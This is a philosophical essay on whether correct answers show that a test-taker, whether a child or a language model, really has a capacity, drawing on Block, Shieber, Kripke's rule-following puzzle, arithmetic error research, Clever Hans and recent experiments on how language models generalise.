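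Block considers a similar objection about conversation, that his machine works only up to a fixed length. He replies that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. A critic may say that people could go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never tired or died. Block agrees, but points out that the critic is now describing the mechanisms inside people. The pupil also has limits, and will never divide a number with a trillion digits. A teacher who says that the pupil could do it given enough time and paper is relying on the fact that the pupil's steps would still apply. So the idea of an open-ended capacity already depends partly on how the answers are produced.

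### What intelligence is and what counts as evidence of it

Block argues that good behaviour, even in every possible situation, is not enough to make a system intelligent. His argument does not establish the stronger claim that behaviour is poor evidence of intelligence. A positive pregnancy test is very good evidence of pregnancy, even though it is not the same thing as being pregnant and can be wrong. Block himself says that people normally find out whether a system is intelligent by examining how it responds.

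Ryle's twenty divisions need only be good evidence that a boy can divide. After seeing them, a teacher can have no reasonable doubt that he can, even though a machine that looks up its answers in a vast table is conceivable. A machine like this, which Block describes, should worry a tester only to the extent that the system under test is likely to work that way.

### The reply from size

The obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine for conversation. Block discusses an estimate based on the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains a hundred, the machine would have to store about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

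Division shows more clearly when this reply works. There are 900,000 six-digit numbers and 900 three-digit numbers, so a table that divides each six-digit number by each three-digit number has 810 million entries. If the entries are in a fixed order, the table doesn't need to store the questions, and three bytes are enough for each quotient and remainder. The table takes up about 2.4 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. For twenty-digit numbers divided by ten-digit ones, the table would have about 8 × 10²⁹ entries of nine bytes each. Storing them would take nearly a billion one-terabyte drives for every person on Earth.

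| Divisions in the table | Number of entries | Storage needed |
|---|---|---|
| Four-digit by two-digit | 810,000 | About 2.4 megabytes |
| Six-digit by three-digit | 810 million | About 2.4 gigabytes |
| Twenty-digit by ten-digit | About 8 × 10²⁹ | About 7 × 10¹⁸ one-terabyte drives |

In the largest range, a machine with a million billion stored answers would hold only about one in 800 trillion of those it might need, so it would almost certainly fail on a single problem chosen at random. In the smaller ranges, a machine with a complete table would get every problem right, so setting more problems from the same range would not expose it. A machine could store 810,000 divisions, far more than a boy could memorise, in less space than many photographs take up. Variety therefore rules out pure storage only if the range of cases is too large for the system to store and the tester draws problems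 from the whole of that range.

### Shieber's proof by questioning

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber makes the reply from size precise. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he grants that Block's machine is logically possible. He then asks what a test could show if we allowed a tiny chance of error and considered only machines that could exist in this universe.

His model is the interactive proof, a procedure in which one party convinces another of something by answering random questions. Suppose someone claims to know that two complicated networks of points and lines have different structures. The questioner secretly picks one of the two, redraws it with the points shuffled, and asks which network it was. If the structures differ, someone with enough computing power can tell. If they are the same, the drawing contains no information about which network was picked, so anyone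 can only guess. A guesser has about one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row.

To apply this to conversation, Shieber has to say how much a system must be able to do. For the sake of illustration, he counts it as having a general capacity if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible series of remarks, whether or not anyone ever tries them. The tester picks *k* of these series at random and passes the system if it responds sensibly to more than three-quarters of them. The probability that a system without the capacity passes is then less than

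$$e^{-k/16}$$

That probability is about 1 in 500 for 100 trials and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. These figures hold only if the tester chooses each trial independently, with every possible series equally likely.

The space needed to store the replies for one conversation grows in proportion to the conversation's length. But the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with length, so a table of replies that covered half of them would have to grow exponentially too. At some length, the table becomes too big for any physical machine.

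To find that length, Shieber assumes only that the machine is no larger than the universe. He supposes that every region of the smallest size physics allows stores one bit, which gives about 10¹⁸⁴ bits for the part of the universe that could affect a given place. He rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 10²⁰⁰ different texts of 670 characters. A text of that length has about 140 words and takes less than a minute to speak. If the estimate of storage were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the necessary length would rise only to about 800 words, or less than five minutes of speech.

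So a machine that does well in enough random conversations of this length is almost certainly not looking up all its replies. Shieber claims that this answers Block's argument against the test. He does not claim to have shown that the machine is intelligent, and he leaves open that some other argument against the test might succeed.

He also describes a six-line program that can pass two tests at once without any intelligence. It sends each judge's remarks to the other judge, much as Jones did at chess. The program needs almost no storage, so the argument from size does not rule it out. The tester has to prevent this kind of outside help by other means.

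Shieber adds that such a test convinces only the person who runs it. Someone who reads the transcript afterwards cannot tell whether the tester chose the questions at random and kept them secret. A company could publish an impressive conversation on a topic it had prepared its system to handle, and the transcript would look exactly like one from a real test.

### Block's answer that possibility in principle is enough

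Block had already considered the objection from size and replied that his machine need only be logically possible. The theory he attacks is meant to define intelligence, and such a definition fails if even one conceivable system satisfies it without being intelligent. Similarly, a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive would be wrong even if nobody could yet say exactly what life is.

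Block also suggested that the machine might be physically possible after all, since its tapes could fit inside a human head if some region of the universe contained infinitely divisible matter. Shieber replies that this conflicts with current physics, which limits how much information any region can hold, however finely matter divides. Shieber's objection does not affect Block's main reply, which does not require the machine to be physically possible.

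A defender of the behavioural definition might add a condition, so that intelligence is the ability to respond sensibly without a store that grows exponentially. Block replies that this concedes his point, because the new condition is about what happens inside the system. Shieber agrees that the condition is internal, but argues that outward behaviour can show that a system meets it, given modest assumptions about physics. The two positions are compatible, because intelligence could depend on internal processing that a tester learns about by asking questions.

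### McDermott's doubts about the table

The computer scientist Drew McDermott thinks philosophers have accepted Block's example too easily. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he calculates the size of the tree for a realistic test. Even if each remark by the judge is limited to 500 characters and uses mostly common words, there are still about 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at a single turn. For a conversation with about fifty exchanges, the number of points in the tree has more than 17,000 digits.

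These numbers matter because people often conclude from Block's argument that a clever programmer could pass the test with a collection of tricks. Block encourages this conclusion when he proposes a hybrid machine that combines a fairly small number of stored conversations with some tricks like ELIZA's. Such a machine need only do as well as ordinary people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble.

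McDermott objects that the tricks for shrinking the table change the argument. Suppose that a judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to repeat the name. A pure table needs a separate set of branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A programmer can merge them by having the machine store the name in memory and retrieve it later. This saves a vast amount of space, but it is also a simple form of remembering what someone has said. Making the table small enough to exist would take a great many such tricks. McDermott thinks that finding them would amount to serious research in artificial intelligence, and that the resulting machine would no longer be obviously stupid.

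McDermott also questions whether the complete table would be stupid. He would disqualify a table that a team of people had written, because the judge would in effect be talking to the team after a delay. But suppose researchers one day write a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to talk as she does. Software tools routinely speed up programs by doing some of the work in advance. McDermott shows that a long series of such changes could turn the Aunt Bertha program into a list of instructions equivalent to Block's table, without changing what it says. He finds no step at which the program would stop being intelligent, and concludes that we cannot rule out that the table is intelligent too.

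This is a good reason to be less certain about the toaster comparison, but it does not refute Block. If you remove grains from a heap of sand one at a time, eventually there is no heap, even though no single grain makes the difference. In a simpler case, a programmer could run an ordinary division program on all 810 million problems and save the results in a table. The program does the dividing while the table is being built, and afterwards the machine only looks up answers. Block would judge the machine by how simple its processing is when it replies. He holds that his own machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident, without any programmers.

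McDermott also reports a reply by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who point out that Turing never offered a definition of thinking. On their reading, Turing claimed only that in the actual world, where no machine could hold or search the table, a machine that does well in the imitation game thinks. McDermott does not see what difference this makes, but it matters a great deal for evidence, because a tester examining a real system can ignore a rival explanation that no real system could fit.

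### How far language models resemble Block's machine

Language models have made Block's example seem less remote, because they store a great deal of human writing and produce fluent replies. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) suggest treating Block's machine as a null hypothesis, which researchers assume first and then try to refute. They compare this with animal research, where scientists try to rule out reflexes and simple conditioning before crediting an animal with anything more sophisticated.

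The hypothesis deserves to be taken seriously. Researchers have trained neural networks on data with random labels, where no rule connects a case with its answer, and the networks could still learn the answers to millions of cases. Millière and Buckner say that some of GPT-4's feats may come from this kind of retrieval, which they compare to a student finding the answer key to a test on the internet. But they argue that language models are more than lookup tables, because the models also produce new text.

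A language model's size is also evidence against pure storage. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, about 29 per parameter, which is much more text than the parameters could hold word for word. The model had to compress what it learned, and one way to compress many examples is to find something they have in common. But this limit applies to the training text as a whole. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, many times the size of a complete table of six-digit by three-digit divisions. Its size alone therefore does not rule out stored answers for a particular range of problems.

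Block's machine has a prepared reply for every possible remark, whereas a language model has to answer many questions that are not in its training data. The more plausible alternative to a general capacity is therefore a mixture of remembered answers and shortcuts that cover many of the gaps.

The argument from size does not rule out such a mixture. Suppose a system stores the answers to many small divisions and handles larger ones with a method that goes wrong only when the answer contains three zeros in a row. This method needs hardly more storage than the correct one, and it works on numbers of any length. When a twenty-digit number is divided by a ten-digit one, fewer than 1 in 100 answers contain three zeros in a row. Given twenty such problems at random, the system would get them all right almost nine times out of ten. It would also easily meet Shieber's standard for a general capacity,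 which requires success in only half of all cases.

For many purposes, a method that fails so rarely is good enough. But the failures are concentrated in answers with long runs of zeros, so someone whose work happened to produce many such answers would find the system unreliable despite its excellent overall score.

### When a possible rival should count

A tester can always imagine another explanation of a system's success, and so needs a way to tell which alternatives matter. In discussing inference to the best explanation, Wu (2026, *Map Users and Mapmakers*) holds that a rival explanation does not defeat a well-supported one merely by being logically possible, since scientists never eliminate every alternative they can imagine. A rival deserves more weight when it predicts all the evidence of the kind the inference relies on. More evidence of that kind cannot then decide between the two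 explanations.

In Wu's main example, two systems have the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. Both can answer every question about which places connect and what the shortest route is, including questions nobody has asked before. They then receive reports about a different set of connections among six places. One system makes a new map, and the other keeps using the old one. No question about the original map could have revealed this difference. To know whether a system can make maps, someone has to give it something new to map or have other evidence about how it learns.

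The same reasoning shows how much weight to give each rival explanation in the case of division. A complete table for twenty-digit numbers is logically possible but could not physically exist, so it should not weaken the conclusion that a system calculates its answers. A complete table for six-digit numbers could easily exist. It agrees with a real method on every six-digit by three-digit problem, so a thousand more of those problems would not help, but a few with longer numbers would. A mixture of memory and shortcuts is harder to rule out, because it could easily exist and may agree with the real method on almost every problem of any length. To detect it, the tester has to either have some idea of what the shortcuts might be and set problems on which they fail, or find out how the system works inside.

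## The objection that any finite record of answers fits many rules

A tester who suspects that a system goes wrong on answers with three zeros in a row can check by setting a problem with such an answer. A more radical objection is that ruling out one faulty rule always leaves others, because the correct answers to any finite set of problems also fit infinitely many rules other than division. If so, neither twenty nor twenty million right answers can show which rule the boy is following.

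The objection comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In section 185, a teacher trains a pupil to write out series of numbers. Given the order "+2", the pupil writes 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, and he makes no mistakes in tests up to 1,000. When the teacher asks him to continue past 1,000, he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. The teacher protests that he should have added two, and the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. Perhaps he naturally understands the order as "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000 and 6 up to 3,000".

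The teacher may reply that the right number is the one he meant when he gave the order. Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, explains that Wittgenstein then asks whether the teacher also meant that the pupil should write 1,868 after 1,866, 100,036 after 100,034, and so on without end. No teacher has thought of all those steps, so what he had in mind seems to settle which number is right no better than the pupil's written answers do.

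### Quus, grue and a rival to long division

The philosopher Saul Kripke made the puzzle famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, *quus*:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

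If that is what you meant, you should have answered 5. Every sum you have ever done fits both functions. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild and no doubt false, but if it is false, some fact about you must make it false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic allows any kind of fact, about behaviour or the mind, and considers and rejects at least ten candidates. The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what anyone means by any word. Kripke calls this conclusion "insane and intolerable" and looks for a way to avoid it.

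Nelson Goodman had already described a similar puzzle about prediction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Something is *grue* if it is green before some future time *t* and blue from then on. Every emerald people have examined so far was green, but this record fits the hypothesis that emeralds are grue just as well as it fits the hypothesis that they are green. The same observations therefore seem to support both the prediction that emeralds will be green after *t* and the prediction that they will be blue.

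It is easy to write down a rival to long division. Let *T* be the set of all the division problems that a pupil has done so far, including those in the test, and let *a* ÷ *b* be the whole-number part of the answer. Then define *quivision* as

$$a \text{ quivided by } b = \begin{cases} a \div b & \text{if the problem is in } T \\ (a \div b) + 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the pupil has done 7,488 ÷ 24, quivision gives 312, just as division does. If he has not yet done 9,576 ÷ 24, quivision gives 400 instead of 399. The tester can set that problem, and if the pupil writes 399, his answer rules out this version of quivision. But a new version with the problem added to *T* fits the whole record. Ryle's conditions do not help, because even a varied and unfamiliar problem becomes part of the record once the pupil answers it. There are 810,000 divisions of a four-digit number by a two-digit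 one, so after twenty of them 809,980 remain. The number of rules that fit the twenty answers but give an answer one too high for at least one of the others has more than 240,000 digits.

### Three questions to keep apart

We can ask three different questions about the pupil: what he means by "÷", what he will write next, and what the tester has good reason to believe about either. Kripke's sceptic asks about meaning. He grants that people remember their past sums perfectly and calculate accurately, and asks whether there is any fact about what they meant.

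The answer a person gives can differ from the one required by the rule they mean. A tired pupil may mean division and still write the wrong number. In the sceptic's story, someone who meant quus gets confused and says 125.

Ryle's claim is about the other two questions. The teacher wants to know whether the boy will go on getting divisions right, and whether twenty right answers are a good reason to think so. The teacher sets the standard, so a boy who quivides perfectly still cannot divide, whatever he has in mind.

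The sceptic can ask what the teacher means by "division". If nothing settles that, there is no fact about which capacity the test is for. But then there is also no fact about what any other sentence means, including the sceptic's own. Because this doubt applies to all language, it is not a reason to distrust examinations in particular.

### What the pupil would do

The sceptic can raise the same objection against the reply that pupils learn procedures, not lists of answers. Someone can learn to add by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them, which works for heaps of any size. But the sceptic can answer that this person may always have used "count" to mean *quount*, which agrees with counting only in the cases met so far. Similarly, "bring down the next digit" might have meant "bring down the next digit unless the number is longer than any you have seen". If the pupil cites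 another rule to explain the first, the sceptic can reinterpret that rule in the same way.

A better reply appeals to dispositions. Someone who means addition would say 125 if asked for 68 + 57, and someone who means quus would say 5. Perhaps what people mean by "plus" depends on the answers they are disposed to give.

Kripke objects that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before reading them to the end, and nobody has any disposition to add those. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for such numbers, so no answer a person would give distinguishes the two.

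Kripke also objects that dispositions include mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Smith always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong. But if Smith's dispositions determine what Smith means, Smith means some other function, and 28 is the correct answer. Kripke thinks both difficulties arise because a disposition concerns what someone will say, while meaning concerns what they ought to say.

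Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, found the argument from finitude unconvincing. Physicists know that the volume of an ideal gas would vary inversely with its pressure, although they do not know everything else that would be true if such gases existed. We might likewise know that a person with enough time and memory would go on adding. But Boghossian admitted that not every idealisation is fair. A tortoise does not have the ability to overtake a hare just because it would if it were much bigger and faster. He thought it was up to Kripke to show that the idealisation about adding was unfair.

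By 2015 he had come to think that it was. Adding the longest numbers might take a brain the size of the universe. A person with such a brain might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that does not mean the rest of us have the potential to become world champion.

The argument from error is harder to answer. In 2020 Jared Warren proposed counting only the answers people give when clear-headed, and requiring that their errors become proportionately rarer as they answer more questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who means a quus-like function and keeps answering wrongly could also meet these conditions. To rule this out, Warren would have to assume that the person means addition, which is what he set out to explain.

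Testers can make this assumption without arguing in a circle, because they already know what addition is and only want to know how often Smith's answers agree with it. Smith's answer of 28 is wrong whatever Smith means, and no employer needs anyone to add numbers too long to read. So dispositions may be what a tester wants to discover, even if they are inadequate as a theory of meaning. But the tester still cannot use this reply to work out which dispositions a pupil has, because a pupil disposed to divide and one disposed to quivide would have given the same twenty answers.

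### Simpler and more natural rules

In 1983 the philosopher David Lewis defended the common-sense response to Kripke's sceptic, that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas "quadding" means doing something different. On his view, some properties are objectively more natural than others, and the more natural ones are better candidates for what people mean. Quaddition is less natural than addition because it joins two unlike cases with an "or".

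Critics doubt that Lewis's notion of naturalness applies to mathematical functions. Kripke and Crispin Wright also object to appeals to simplicity, because they think people know directly what they mean by "plus", without working out which hypothesis best explains their past answers.

The second objection concerns people's knowledge of their own meanings, so it does not affect the teacher, who infers the boy's method from his answers. The teacher also has good reason to dismiss quivision. A boy following it would have to add one only on problems he had not done before, and nothing in how children learn arithmetic would produce such a method.

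However, simplicity can also favour the wrong rule. The pupil who drops zeros follows a shorter procedure than the correct one, so a teacher who prefers simple rules would choose the faulty procedure until a problem came up on which the two give different answers.

Judgements of simplicity also depend on the terms one starts with. Goodman imagined people who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" applies to things that are blue before *t* and green from then on. Our word "green" would look complicated to them, because they would have to define it as grue before *t* and bleen afterwards. A similar difficulty arises with machines, since a method that looks strange to a teacher may be easy for a neural network to learn. In mathematical treatments of testing, such judgements become explicit assumptions about which rules are possible, and the number of tests needed depends on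 those assumptions.

### Correction by other people

Kripke's solution accepts that no fact about a person fixes what that person means. He asks instead when other people are entitled to say that Jones means addition. They are entitled to if Jones's answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones, and his mistakes are ordinary ones, such as forgetting to carry, rather than bizarre ones, such as answering 5 to 68 + 57. Such judgements are useful, for example, to a customer who asks for five apples and needs a grocer who counts as other people do.

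Correction by others also makes it possible for an answer to seem right to the person giving it and still be wrong. On Kripke's view, someone who had lived alone since birth would have no such check, so whatever seemed right to them would be right.

Simon Blackburn replied that a community faces the same problem as an individual. Its dispositions are finite as well, so its members may all be following the same quus-like rule, and whatever seems right to all of them will count as right. Boghossian reports a related complaint, that a whole community could misuse a word without anyone noticing. He thinks a defender of the community view would have to accept a weaker notion of truth than the ordinary one.

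The appeal to a community therefore faces the same problem as the appeal to an individual when it is used to explain meaning. It still works as a description of how people judge one another, and that description is close to Ryle's. Kripke does not specify how many answers must agree, he considers how a person goes wrong, and he allows later answers to overturn the verdict. Someone who accepted his whole argument would not have to change how they set long-division examinations.

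John McDowell doubts that Wittgenstein meant to raise a sceptical problem. On his reading, which Ginsborg describes, the mistake is to suppose that we must work out from the outside what rule people follow, as if their words were meaningless marks. People who can count in twos can recognise that a pupil is adding two. Ginsborg thinks this still credits the pupil with too much. Children learn rules by continuing series, so the pupil who writes 1,004 goes wrong in a more basic way, by failing to go on as he did before.

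Both accounts fit a teacher and a child who share a language and a way of life. They are less helpful for a language model, because people disagree about whether a model takes part in such practices or only reproduces the text that people write while taking part in them.

### Doubt about all induction

The most important reply for testing is that the doubt applies to every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Past sunrises are consistent with the sun rising every day, but also with it rising only until next Tuesday. The blog post *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* points out that we examine children on addition and test computer chips before we rely on them. These checks do not refute the sceptic, but they give what the post calls an "operational guarantee", which is all anyone needs in practice.

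Kripke's argument concerns meaning, so it is not simply a doubt about induction. But a critic who uses quus to argue that right answers are no reason to expect more right answers has turned it into one. That doubt applies equally to alternatives to testing, such as inspecting a network's mechanisms. Suppose a researcher looks inside a network and finds a mechanism that carries digits. The researcher has watched it work on a finite number of sums, and a mechanism that carried digits only in those sums would have looked the same.

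This reply does not make every extrapolation safe. People who have seen a bridge carry cars should not assume that it will carry a train. Similarly, a tester who has set only four-digit numbers needs a reason to think that longer ones will make no difference. A teacher has that reason from experience with other children, who may make more slips in longer sums but do not usually lose the method at a particular length. Some language models come much closer to losing the method in that way.

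### Language models that stop adding correctly

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, use Kripke's argument to criticise how researchers evaluate language models. They compare a model's training data to the past sums of Kripke's adder. Researchers often test a model on problems that differ in some respect from its training data, and take success as evidence that it has learned the rule. Barman and colleagues reply that these problems are only another finite set of cases. They add that other people continually correct a human speaker, whereas a benchmark only compares a model's answers with a fixed record of past judgements.

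In one set of experiments, models were trained to add numbers up to a certain length and then tested on longer ones. The last row of the table shows a model that received extra help lining up the columns of digits.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
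| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column help | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

At this accuracy, Lucie-7B would have about a three in four chance of answering twenty sums of the familiar lengths without a mistake. A tester who set only such sums would have no warning of what happens when the numbers are a few digits longer.

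This resembles quus, but a model that fails on long numbers may be losing track of which digit belongs in which column rather than following a different rule. The column help greatly improved the results on longer numbers, even though it contained no instructions for carrying. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate the ability to represent long numbers from the ability to add them.

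They then tested ten open models, whose parameters anyone can download, on two abilities they consider necessary for going beyond finite examples. One is abstraction, which here means replacing particular numbers with variables. The other is recursion, or applying a rule repeatedly to its own results.

To test abstraction, the researchers used 214 pairs of word problems based on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to write a formula for her income, (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. It is then given its own formula and has to apply it to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The correct answer is $3,485. The researchers also asked each model to solve the second problem directly.

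Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B did almost equally well when solving the problems directly, scoring 91.6 and 90.2 percent. On this transfer task they scored 86.9 and 72.0 percent, a gap of about 15 points that an ordinary benchmark score would not have shown.

Raising the largest number in each problem to thirteen digits lowered accuracy on transfer to 43.5 percent for Qwen3-32B and 30.4 percent for Qwen3-8B. For 191 problems, Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula in both conditions, but it applied the formula correctly in 181 of them with the original numbers and in only 90 with the large ones. When the researchers gave it the large numbers with their variable names and asked for the answer directly, it scored only slightly higher, at 45.3 percent. Much of the fall therefore seems to come from exact arithmetic on long numbers rather than from the formulas, and most people could not do that arithmetic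 reliably in their heads either.

The test of recursion was closer to Ryle's classroom. The prompt gave a complete rule for addition: add the last two digits and any carry, write the resulting digit at the front of the answer, remove the last digits, and repeat until none are left. The model had to record every step and then give the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers but only 39 of 100 with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82 percent to zero.

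Even the correct sums did not show that the model had used the rule. Barman and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B executed the rule correctly in only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums. In an appendix, however, they report no correct executions even under a looser check, which is hard to reconcile with this figure. They also report that, across all lengths, only 28 of the model's 594 correct sums matched the result of its own recorded steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, for instance, the model's steps led to 100,000, but it gave the correct answer, 96,460.

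The model evidently had some other way of adding that worked well on short numbers, so the recorded steps, which show that it did not carry out the rule in the prompt, do not show that it could not add. For numbers of 20 digits or more, it even got more sums right when the prompt included the rule than when it was simply asked to add, although it executed the rule badly.

These results come from small open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and all are much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. The researchers also switched off the Qwen3 models' "thinking" mode, in which the models reason at length before answering. Barman and colleagues allow that tools or process supervision (training a model on the intermediate steps as well as the answer) may extend the range over which models succeed. They say this would be consistent with their argument, because such methods add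 structure that finite examples lack. But if failure on longer numbers supports the argument and success is attributed to added structure, it is hard to see what result would count against it.

The experiments are more useful than the philosophical argument behind them. The 214 pairs and the recursive sums are also finite, so a quus-like rule could produce a perfect score on all of them. The reason to test 35-digit sums is that some models add short numbers well but fail on long ones, a finding that does not depend on Kripke's argument.

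## The view that a test is valid only for the kind of test-taker it was built for

The problems a test should include depend on how the test-taker is likely to go wrong. A teacher can find out whether a child can add without setting 35-digit sums, but a test of language models needs to include long numbers.

Specialists in testing hold that the evidence connecting a score with a capacity comes from one population and may not hold in another. Twenty division problems are enough to show that a boy can divide because children go wrong in a limited number of regular ways, but another kind of system may go wrong in different ways. Someone can hold this position and still accept that machines can divide and that testing could show it.

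### How children go wrong in arithmetic

Much of the evidence about children comes from research that the computer scientists John Seely Brown and Richard Burton began in the 1970s. They wanted a computer tutor that could work out why a pupil was making mistakes. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a pupil who added 328 and 917 and got 1,345 instead of 1,245. He had correctly carried a one from the units to the tens, but then added it again in the hundreds. Brown and colleagues suggest that a child who counts carries on his fingers might do this by forgetting to bend them back.

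Another pupil, whenever a column came to ten or more, wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one, so for 2,975 + 1,828 he wrote 3,191. His teacher thought for much of the school year that his answers were random. That sum came from a word problem, which the pupil had understood correctly, but the teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. Brown and colleagues found that pupils are remarkably good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones.

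Most of the later work was on subtraction. The table shows three faulty procedures that children use, along with the correct one.

| Procedure | 86 − 32 | 253 − 118 | 103 − 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct method | 54 | 135 | 58 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column | 54 | 145 | 142 |
| Adds ten to a column without taking one from the next | 54 | 145 | 168 |
| Borrows from a zero by changing it to 9, and goes no further left | 54 | 135 | 158 |

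The first problem reveals none of the faults, because it needs no borrowing. The second reveals two of them but doesn't distinguish between them. Every procedure produces a different answer to the third, so one well-chosen problem is more informative than any number of problems like the first.

In 1978 Brown and Burton reported a test of twelve subtraction problems that could distinguish 1,200 faulty procedures, counting combinations of simpler faults. This is possible because twelve problems marked only as right or wrong can produce 4,096 different patterns, and the digits of the wrong answers distinguish many more.

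In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) report that nearly all the systematic errors they found were small changes to the correct procedure. They accepted that a pupil had a particular fault only if that fault generated every digit of every answer on the pupil's test. After analysing several thousand tests, they were finding few new faults.

They also tried to explain why these faults occur and others do not. A pupil who has forgotten or never learned a step gets stuck, for example when the method says to take one from a zero. The pupil then improvises a way to go on, where a typical computer program would stop. Brown and VanLehn wanted their theory to generate every fault that children show and no "star-bugs", their term for procedures so absurd that experts agree no child will ever use them. Quivision, the made-up rival to division, would be a star-bug.

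The regularity has limits. VanLehn, in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, describes the variety of faults as surprisingly large. According to Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, computer programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. This is a more serious problem for a tutor that has to correct a fault than for an examiner such as Ryle's teacher, who only needs to know whether the boy can divide. A child whose mistakes fit no known fault will still fail the test. A child who gets everything right with a faulty method would mislead the teacher, but neither finding suggests that this is common on a well-designed test.

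### Clever Hans

A horse called Hans became famous in Berlin in the early 1900s for passing tests designed for schoolchildren. His owner, the retired teacher Wilhelm von Osten, had given him lessons for years. Hans answered questions about sums, fractions, dates and spelling by tapping his hoof.

The examination seemed to meet Ryle's conditions. The questions were varied, many were new to Hans, and he could answer strangers when von Osten was not there. In 1904 a commission led by the psychologist Carl Stumpf looked for trickery and found none.

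Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then compared Hans's answers when the questioner knew the answer with his answers when the questioner did not. In one test, the questioner held up a card with a number on it, sometimes without having looked at it. In another, two people each whispered a number to Hans, so that neither of them knew the total. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer, and right less than one time in ten when the questioner did not. He also failed when blinkers stopped him from seeing the questioner.

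Pfungst found the cue. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, they relaxed and their heads rose a little, and he stopped. Most of them didn't know they were doing this. Pfungst could start and stop the tapping by making the same movements on purpose, without asking anything.

More varied questions would not have exposed Hans, because he could read the answer to all of them from the questioner's posture. The commission had looked for deliberate signals, the obvious explanation if a showman is cheating. A different control, in which the questioner did not know the answer, was needed to allow for a test-taker that was much better at reading posture than at arithmetic. A boy who can divide would pass this control easily, since he can work out 7,368 ÷ 24 even if his teacher has not done the sum.

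Something similar happens with machines. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described an image-recognition system that identified photographs of horses partly by a copyright notice printed on many of them. They called such systems "Clever Hans" predictors. A human examiner would be unlikely to check for this, because no child asked to find the horse would look at the copyright notice.

### Keystone sets

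Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) state the position mathematically in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They ask why a few questions are enough to show that a person understands a concept, and when the same questions are enough for a language model.

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all pieces of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function

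$$f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0, 1\}$$

that gives 1 to each text it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. The set $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains all the interpretations that people might have, and every member of it except $f^*$ is a way in which a person could misunderstand the concept. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, for example, will accept and reject the wrong poems in a predictable way.

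A *keystone set* $S$ is a smallest set of texts for which

$$\text{if } f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*.$$

In other words, nobody in the population could judge all the texts in $S$ correctly while misunderstanding the concept. If children used only the four subtraction procedures in the table above, the single text "103 − 45 = 58" would be a keystone set, because only children using the correct method would judge it valid.

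Let $\mathcal{F}_l$ be the set of interpretations that language models might have. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a keystone set for people is also a valid test for models if $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$. They use the term *potemkin understanding* for cases where a model answers the keystone questions correctly but has the wrong interpretation. The name comes from the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

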